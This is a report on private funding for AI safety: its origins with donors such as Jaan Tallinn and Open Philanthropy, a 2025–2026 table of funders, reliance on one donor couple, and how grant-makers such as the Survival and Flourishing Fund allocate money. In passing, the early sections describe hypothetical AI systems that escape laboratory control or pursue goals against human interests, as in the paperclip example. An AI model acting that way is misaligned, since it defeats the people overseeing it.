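# Philanthropic funding for AI safety: who pays, the case for investing in AI companies, and what the money has achieved

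## What is AI safety philanthropy, and how did it begin?

AI safety philanthropy is private funding for research, policy work and training meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2009, a small group of donors has paid for much of this work. Two fortunes, one from Skype and one from Facebook, fund the largest grant-makers, which choose recipients and give or recommend the money. Many of the donors came out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Frontier AI companies build the most capable models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some donors also bought shares or took board seats in frontier companies, so the same person could fund research into a danger and own part of a company that might cause it.

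### What the money pays for

These donors worry about very large harms, up to human extinction. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that helped to set up one of the main grant-makers, published an early overview of the subject for donors, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It described two broad routes to disaster. People could turn a very capable system into a weapon or a tool of social control, or someone could build a powerful system whose goals conflict with human interests and then lose control of it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrated loss of control with an imaginary factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. The AI understands its instructions but follows them to the letter, and they omit everything else that people care about.

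GiveWell's advisers wanted technical research on systems that could learn what people value, instead of having programmers write it down, and that could accurately predict when they were likely to be wrong. They also wanted systems to make decisions that humans could understand and to perform reliably when the setting changed. Researchers call the task of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend "alignment". Policy work covers issues such as legal liability and autonomous weapons, and donors pay for summer schools and fellowships to bring new people into the field. In 2015 GiveWell still thought it premature to campaign for regulation because the risks and policy options were so poorly understood.

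### Why donors expected others not to pay

The economic argument for philanthropy is that safety research is a public good. A company that pays for it bears the whole cost, but everyone benefits if it prevents a catastrophe, including the company's competitors and people not yet born. Because a company can sell a more capable system, one would expect private money to go to capability and leave safety underfunded. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, made a similar point to reporters, saying that all the investment up to then had gone into making systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015).

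Governments fund plenty of research that no company would buy, but they mostly rely on established scientists to judge what deserves money, and those scientists kept away from AI safety. GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had given the risks limited attention before January 2015. Francesca Rossi, then president of a large international AI conference, said that FLI's first grants filled a gap in international funding programmes (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). She was not neutral, since she had just won one of the grants, but budgets from the time support her claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, ran on about $1 million a year.

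Small budgets show that a field is neglected, but not that more money would help, and GiveWell conceded that nobody could know in advance whether the research would reduce any risk. It also raised the objection that if the largest dangers were still decades away, early grants would be wasted, because people working closer to the time would know more and would do the important work. GiveWell answered that a research field takes years to grow, and that many of the AI researchers in one survey had given a 10 percent chance that machines would match typical humans at most professions within ten years. This answer is somewhat persuasive even to a reader who distrusts the survey, since a donor who waits for certainty about the timing can't recover the years in which students might have trained.

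### Grants, investments and political donations

A donor can fund the field through grants, investments or political donations, which the law treats differently. A grant is a gift for a purpose. Under American tax law, a donor to a charity can deduct the gift from taxable income, up to a ceiling, but may take nothing of value in return. The charity owes the donor reports at most. An investment brings no tax relief when it is made, but it buys property that may rise in value and may give the investor a say in how the company behaves. A political donation goes to a candidate, a party or a committee that campaigns for them. It isn't deductible and gives the donor no enforceable claim, since a politician who sold a vote for it would commit a crime. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so a donor who wants to influence an election has to use money that hasn't been given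 to a charity.

A few legal terms help explain what donors could and could not do. A share is a unit of ownership that entitles its holder to part of any dividend and part of the price if someone buys the company. A voting share also gives its holder a vote at shareholders' meetings, most importantly on who sits on the board. Non-voting shares carry only the financial rights. Someone with a board seat is a director, who helps appoint and dismiss the chief executive and owes legal duties to the company, regardless of who appointed them. A board observer may attend board meetings but cannot vote. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets tax relief when paying into it and can recommend grants from it later.

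A donor to AI safety research can also be an investor in the company that receives the gift. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, was an early investor in Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He later gave Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000, and 50 Bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. His investment firm held just under 9 percent of Faculty's shares, according to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020). Tallinn said he donated cryptocurrency because selling it first would have incurred capital gains tax and left him less to give. The money was for safety research, but if it made Faculty more valuable, his firm's shares would have gained value too.

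### The first donors

Tallinn began giving after reading an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who expected machines far cleverer than people to end human civilisation. He had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company, and he came across the essay, "Staring into the Singularity", in 2007, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* He wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's essays and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. In about 2009 the two men met at a café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Tallinn then gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. By 2018 he had given the institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, more than $600,000.

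Kahn instead traces Tallinn's worries to his early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. The dates don't fit, because DeepMind started only in 2010. In a 2018 interview published by Effective Altruism Global, Tallinn also credits Yudkowsky's writing, especially the idea that an AI able to improve itself might escape control in a laboratory. Tallinn was therefore already afraid of the technology when he bought shares in a company developing it.

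For some years Tallinn gave a little seed money to smart people who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction, and gave more to those who stayed and produced something. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and contributed close to $200,000. By 2018 he had backed between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. Almost all were non-profits, because he believed that nobody who aims at both profit and the good of the world will do very well at either. Tallinn recalled in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that when he took up the subject, almost everyone who knew anything about it, apart from a few people at FHI in Oxford, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he found his collaborators there.

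### 2015: the first grants programme

In 2014 Tallinn also helped to found FLI, which brought the subject to academic computer science. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind signed it, as did the heads of AI research at Facebook and Microsoft. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, then gave FLI $10 million for a grants programme, most of it meant for technical research. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January.

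About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. In July FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Three of the projects tried to have AI systems learn human preferences by watching behaviour, one worked on systems that explain their decisions, and another studied human control over autonomous weapons. Part of the money went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

A newcomer, the Open Philanthropy Project, gave $1,186,000 of the $7 million, in an award that the grant record, Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, dates to August 2015. GiveWell had set up Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015. Its staff then read the first-round applications to FLI with the help of a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, and concluded that Musk's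 contribution, capped at $6 million, would leave promising proposals without money. Musk's terms also required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years, which made it nearly impossible to use the full sum on projects that lasted only one or two.

In its account of this grant, Open Philanthropy said it thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found funding elsewhere. It gave anyway, partly because this was the field's first formal call for proposals and a rejection might have put good academics off the subject for years. It also had doubts about the selection. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums were part of the reason, and that this helped explain why relatively few winning projects involved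 deep learning, the method behind today's large models.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority for the year. He judged causes on three criteria, and rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglect by others and reasonable on whether money could make progress. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so most of the literature lists its earlier grants under the old name. According to the press release for the change, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 across all its causes, of which AI is only one.

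### Growth to 2022

Tallinn decided in about 2017 to give much faster. He explained, half-jokingly, that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case there would be no point in having saved the most money by then. He couldn't easily read hundreds of applications himself, so he asked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had begun by helping research institutes, to "institutionalize" him, as he put it. The charity later handed the work on, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as its main donor, started making grants in 2019.

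Tallinn also made his giving harder to back out of by publishing a commitment for 2020 to 2024, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, which tied each year's minimum to the price of Ether. The minimum for 2021 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price, $718.11, or about $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million of grants that year across all causes, including $1.9 million to funds that pass money on to others. The formula protects recipients if he changes his mind, but a crash in Ether's price would still reduce what he owes them.

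Figures for the whole field in these years are rough, and they count different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Open Philanthropy alone awarded about $73 million in 2022, according to its grants database. These figures don't form a consistent series, partly because Open Philanthropy often records a multi-year grant in the year of the award. Even so, the field's annual spending grew from a few million dollars in 2015 to many times that in 2022.

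The number of recipients also grew. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic among the organisations that started in 2021, and dates the expansion of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to the same year. Anthropic was a company, and one of its founders, Amodei, had read grant applications for Open Philanthropy six years earlier. Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, launched in 2022 and closed the same year, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

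### Other foundations, other names

Other AI philanthropy addresses harms that AI systems already cause, such as racial bias in facial recognition. The Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations fund this work, usually under the heading of "ethical AI" or technology for good. ABC News reported that the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched in 2021, raised $3.7 million from these three and two other funders. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022 from donors including the Knight and Hewlett foundations. The estimates of AI safety spending above generally leave out such funding, which is large enough to change the totals.

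The division partly reflects conviction. Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and non-profits together, told Popular Science that neglecting near-term problems could itself lead to a world nobody wants to live in. According to the same article, Tallinn told a dinner companion that near-term risks did not interest him. The division is less sharp in practice. His gifts to Faculty funded research on bias, privacy and transparency in present systems, and he defended them to Kahn by arguing that a system whose workings people can inspect would also be safer to use if it were smarter than they are.

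## Who gives the money now, and how much rests on a few donors?

Donors expect to put close to $2 billion into AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. The most detailed public count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people post projects for donors to fund. The table uses the bulletin's figures for thirteen funders, last updated on 1 November 2026, and adds FLI, whose grants the bulletin lists separately.

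| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Facebook) | Technical research, policy, training; finds most grantees itself |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
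| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises | AI policy, digital sentience, controls built into hardware |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors, none dominant | Safety work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn (Skype); Moskovitz joined in 2026 | Limits on AI development, constructive uses of AI |
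| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz, smaller donors | Projects chosen by part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric Schmidt (Google) and Wendy Schmidt | Academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Coefficient Giving and others | Small, fast grants to newcomers |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | Individuals and young organisations |
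| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Individual donors | Publicly posted projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (as the Long-Term Future Fund) | $4M | Donations and its predecessor's reserves | Individuals and new projects |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.1M | No figure | Private gifts | Risk management, online media about AI's dangers |
| **Total without FLI** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | | |

### How solid the totals are

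Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, so the same money can be counted in both organisations' rows. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly change the overall picture. That must be true for BlueDot, whose row for 2026 totals only $11 million.

Guesswork in the figures is a bigger problem. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials it has since taken down. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers its other causes, including animal welfare. Manifund credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with $40 million based on private communications, but the estimate in its own grants database is $25 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it had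 not published a list of them by November. Some errors instead make the total too low. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months but counts as zero for 2025 because it gives no figure for that year.

Coefficient Giving's row affects the total far more than any of these. In September, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put the year's AI safety commitments on course for more than $1 billion, with over $150 million for biosecurity counted separately. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Earlier in 2026 it had expected to move about $1 billion across AI and biosecurity together, and Manifund's profile still describes the sum as money for catastrophic risks in general. Either description would make the AI part smaller than the table shows, but the September figures are newer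 and count AI safety separately.

But these are commitments, and recipients will spend much of the money later. Coefficient promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years. A single grant of $160 million will start Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Only two other funders in the table expect to give more than that in all of 2026. A few such grants can change the annual total substantially, and even people inside the funder find them hard to predict. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

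Manifund got its 2025 figure of $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Neither number is clearly right, because the public lists omit some AI grants and the broader list may include work on other risks.

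### Counting donors instead of organisations

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 percent in 2026. Using Coefficient's own total for 2025 lowers that year's share to 69 percent. The field seems to be depending less on its largest funder, but much of the change comes from a new entry for the OpenAI Foundation, one of the least certain in the data. Without that entry, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62 percent.

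Moskovitz also gives through other organisations. In 2026 he joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had never before run a round for more than one donor. The fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's part is almost exactly what the fund recommended in all of 2025, so nearly all of the increase comes from Moskovitz. He also put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a pooled programme that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, announced in July 2026.

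Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI policy grant-making at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion of AI grants that year from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, not counting the other donors Coefficient advises. With Moskovitz's two other contributions, the couple accounts for about 56 percent of the 2026 total. Tallinn's $34 million and the $10 million he offered to Lightcone Commons come to about 2 percent. He was one of the field's early large donors and his giving hasn't shrunk, but giving from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune is now far larger.

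That fortune is still large enough to fund grants for some time. Good Ventures held $7.94 billion at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which compiles its tax filings. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. At that rate, Good Ventures' 2024 assets would last about four years if it paid for everything and received nothing new. They could last longer, because other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, and the couple can add to the foundation.

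This imbalance makes it hard for organisations to find a second funder. When Muehlhauser complained that grants were waiting because there weren't enough staff to examine them, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five safety organisations able to use another $10 million each. Coefficient (CG) already funded almost all of them. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. One was that it wanted a wider range of funders, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". An organisation that wants to be independent of Coefficient may therefore have to stay smaller than it could be with Coefficient's funding.

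An AI safety group can attract several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others. The announcement doesn't break down the total by funder, so outsiders can't tell how much would be left if Coefficient withdrew.

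A single donor can also share the decisions about grants among many people. Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund goes through twelve part-time recommenders, whom Coefficient doesn't employ, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators. Applicants whom Coefficient has turned down can therefore be considered by someone else. But the pool of judges is also small. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and his adviser Caleb Parikh both evaluate for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's AI safety programme. Astralis and GTR are more independent, because they draw on European fortunes and give under their own names. Astralis also refuses money from large AI companies and their employees.

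### The FTX Future Fund

The field briefly had a second very large donor. In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund and said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By August it had announced roughly $32 million for AI safety, though some of it may never have reached the recipients. The announced sum was a little under half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for the whole year, and more than four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $7 million. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit laboratory building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell.

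FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Projects that had been promised grants lost money they had planned to spend. Some that had already received their grants were in trouble too, because American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company demand back certain payments it made before it failed (a "clawback"), so that creditors can share them. Many grants that FTX had paid after 11 August had to be returned. A research group that had already spent such a grant on salaries would owe money it no longer had.

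Ordinary foundations can stop giving, but they rarely ask for old gifts back. FTX's grantees risked having to return money they had already received. To see that risk, they would have had to find out whether FTX was solvent, which its own customers failed to do.

The collapse also changed how Moskovitz, the remaining large donor, saw his position. He wrote in the discussion under Berger's *Linkpost: An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". He said he had thought two big donors were too few, but had taken FTX as a sign that more would follow. After FTX failed, he no longer believed that, and the lack of other donors began to preoccupy him.

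### When Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of its spending in any one area. It said that its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had time for, and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the choice. It also acknowledged that it was probably passing up significant opportunities and hoped that other donors would take some of them on.

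In the forum discussion, Moskovitz wrote that each new cause took his energy as well as his money, because he had to defend it, and that this was harder when he wasn't convinced. One example was funding insect welfare instead of chicken or pig welfare. He had thought about it for a long time without being persuaded, and would have preferred that someone who cared about it take over. He also believed that the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders, and that this was related to how far it had expanded.

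Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but forum users compiled one that included wild animals, farmed insects and shrimp, and "digital minds" (research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally). The cuts seemed small as a share of Good Ventures' budget, but they could be most of the money in a tiny field. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. It reported in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, would sustain its insect work through 2026. Its other projects on wild animals and invertebrates had no secure funding.

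Work on digital minds fared somewhat better, because other funders kept it going with smaller sums. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* describes a joint programme that Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund set up to pay for research and public education on the subject. The programme attracted more good proposals than they could fund. After it closed to applicants, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* was still seeking donors for about $2.5 million of projects that its staff had already vetted. The Navigation Fund later handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute, another foundation. Then in October 2025 Good Ventures said it would consider funding work on digital minds again.

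Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, lost a larger part of its income. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records $2.59 million over two years, mainly for LessWrong, and a further $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. After the 2024 decision, LessWrong lost its support as well. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that two of its three biggest funders had disappeared, leaving the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone said that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. This account comes from a disappointed grantee, but it fits Good Ventures' own statement that it had made the decision. Lightcone asked its readers for about $3 million to cover the next year. By one count, the appeal had raised more than $1.6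 million.

After the 2024 American election, Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this need not discourage anyone, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and years of searching had turned up only a few projects worth supporting. A critic replied that these donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy referred to them, so people thinking of starting a conservative group had good reason not to. Muehlhauser was better placed to know how much money was available, but his search could find only groups that someone had started or proposed, and would miss anyone who had already given up on getting funded. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding more of this work, case by case.

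Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk" when he explained the 2024 decision. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of that reliance. He said its staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built for donors besides Tallinn to use. Another forum user doubted that Open Philanthropy's money could have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that he had wanted the money only for software and running costs, while others would supply the grants. Moskovitz said he was sorry if this had happened and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Two years later, Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which does roughly what Lightspeed Grants was meant to do.

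### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects, including people who wanted a few months to learn or try out an idea. It began in 2017 and made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. A good part of its money came from small donors. In 2022, about half of its income came from direct donations and about 40 percent from Open Philanthropy.

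EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026, but by then it had nearly stopped making grants. It made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million, but only 20 in 2025. The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it gave in all of 2025, so a shortage of donors doesn't explain the decline. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy.

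About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, most of it through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million was used to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee and had published no grants by November. BlueDot has met far more of the demand. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants, more than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years, although BlueDot's grants totalled only $9.15 million. Most were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. Another 95, averaging nearly $60,000, went to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

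In September Coefficient also gave BlueDot a grant to take over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Someone who wanted to retrain could once apply separately to Coefficient and to the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient now sends such people to BlueDot, which has received at least $25.6 million of its $71 million in funding from Coefficient. Applicants may well hear back sooner, since BlueDot decides on career grants in 12 days on average, but they have fewer other places to apply if BlueDot rejects them. The need for such places is clear from grantmaking.ai, an offshoot of Manifund that offered $1 million in 2026 and funded 33 of 581 applications.

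### Other foundations and governments

The table omits a large pool of philanthropic money for AI. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Their priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). The foundations want AI to support human work and creativity instead of replacing them, and they want to protect artists and other workers as AI spreads. John Palfrey, the president of MacArthur, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies, a view that many donors to AI safety share.

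Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, about what Astralis or Macroscopic expects to give in 2026. Including it in that year's total would reduce Coefficient's share from 54 to 51 percent. But it would do little to help a laboratory that lost its Coefficient grant, because a team studying how to keep control of a deceptive AI system has little to offer a programme about labour or the humanities. Security work may be an exception. The coalition is less exposed than the newer funders to a fall in technology shares, because its members made their money in many different industries and decades.

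Governments could reduce the reliance on a single wealthy couple, but their programmes for AI safety research are small and partly depend on the same donors. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safe AI systems over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation now jointly run AI Forge, which gives one-year awards of about $1.5 million for university-led research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

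Berger told Smith that government safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the sums so far support his argument. Coefficient's grant to Resolution would pay for more than a hundred AI Forge awards.

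## How do grant-makers decide whom to fund?

Grant-makers in AI safety mostly seek out the people they fund. Six funders that find most of their grantees themselves account for about 91 percent of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026: Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Two other methods move much less money but are open to almost anyone who applies. In one, funders give individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. In the other, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-process", several evaluators state how valuable each additional dollar to each applicant would be, and software divides a donor's money accordingly.

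### Staff who look for grantees

Coefficient employs specialists who decide what the field lacks and then look for someone to supply it. Its AI teams have 43 people, according to Manifund. Coefficient's public lists for AI and catastrophic risks show 232 grants in 2025, about five per person, so a staff member can spend weeks on a single grant.

Where no suitable organisation exists, Coefficient tries to get one started. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a list of organisations it would like to see, and invited founders to build them. A first attempt can get $200,000 to $2 million, and a group ready to grow can get $20 million to more than $200 million. Coefficient automatically discards submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look as if an AI system wrote them. It also takes ordinary applications for training programmes, events and similar work,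 and promises a decision within three months.

Full-time specialists can follow a grantee for years and compare a proposal with the other work they know of in its subject. But they won't consider a good group that no one at Coefficient has heard of. Staff in one organisation also share managers, colleagues and a main donor, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If Coefficient misjudges a line of research, that affects how more than half of the field's money is spent.

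### Individuals with their own budgets

On Manifund, donors entrust budgets to "regrantors", who can fund a posted project without asking a colleague. Regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within about a week. By late September 2026 it had given $140,000 to five projects. Manifund as a whole sent $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of the year, an average of roughly $42,000 per project.

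The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also delegates funding decisions, through what it calls speculation grants. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks about 40 "speculators", who each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) uses a hypothetical example to explain how a speculator's budget grows or shrinks with the quality of their past choices.

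Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next S-process round, evaluators compare her grant with the most valuable dollar in the round. If they think her $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 of dollars that valuable, and Tallinn has set the reward at three times that value, her budget gains $99,000 and rises to $249,000. If they value the grant at only $10,000, her budget gains $30,000 and rises to $180,000. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that shows how much the fund intends to listen to her, not money she owns.

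This gives Alice a reason to choose carefully beyond her reputation, which is the only reason most regrantors have. But her score arrives within months, usually well before anyone knows whether the Beta Institute achieved anything, so she does well by predicting what the next evaluators will like. Those evaluators may also be much like her, since five of the nine the fund named in 2025 were speculators themselves. The fund ignores evaluators' scores for their own speculation grants, but this doesn't correct for preferences they all share.

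### The S-process, step by step

According to *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn, Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch designed the process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses. The "S" stands for simulation. A charity or company uses one form to request a speculation grant and to enter the next round. A researcher working alone must first find a charity willing to receive the money.

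Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually need a speculation grant before evaluators will consider them. The fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have one within two weeks of the deadline. An evaluator can add another applicant directly but rarely does. According to the fund, over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only applications that reached the evaluators, so the share of applicants who fail to get a speculation grant could still be large.

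The fund deducts the speculation grant from the round's later recommendation. A group with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $200,000 recommendation receives another $150,000. If the recommendation is lower than the speculation grant, the group keeps the difference. In 2025, for example, the Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 but a recommendation of only $383,000.

The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, then read the applications. For each group, a recommender draws a "marginal value" curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the group has already received in the round. The curve can't rise, on the reasoning that a sensible group spends its first dollars on its most important work. Recommenders discuss their curves in a series of meetings and redraw them. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting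 each one direct another dollar. The software combines the two sets of curves and simulates the result, so everyone can see what changing a curve would do. The donor makes the final decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to direct and likes two groups, X and Y. She thinks the first dollar to X is worth 10 points. Each further dollar is worth slightly less, in a straight line, until X has $1 million and further money would be useless. The first dollar to Y is worth only 6 points, but Y could use up to $2 million. If x and y are the amounts each group has received, in millions of dollars, the next dollar is worth

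- 10 − 10x points at X
- 6 − 3y points at Y

The software allocates the money in small steps, each time to the group where the next dollar is worth most. X gets the first $400,000. Its next dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as Y's first, so the two groups share the rest, with Y getting most of it because its curve falls more slowly. If x and y are the grants in millions of dollars, the money runs out when x + y = 0.8 and 10 − 10x = 6 − 3y. X therefore gets about $492,000 and Y about $308,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth about 5.1 points. By the recommender's own curves, this split produces 5.4 million points of value, compared with 4.8 million if everything went to X, her favourite.

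The split depends heavily on how much money she thinks X can use. If X convinces her that it could spend $2 million, its curve becomes 10 − 5x, and it gets the whole $800,000 while Y gets nothing. Applicants therefore have a reason to present large plans, and recommenders have to judge whether they could really use that much money.

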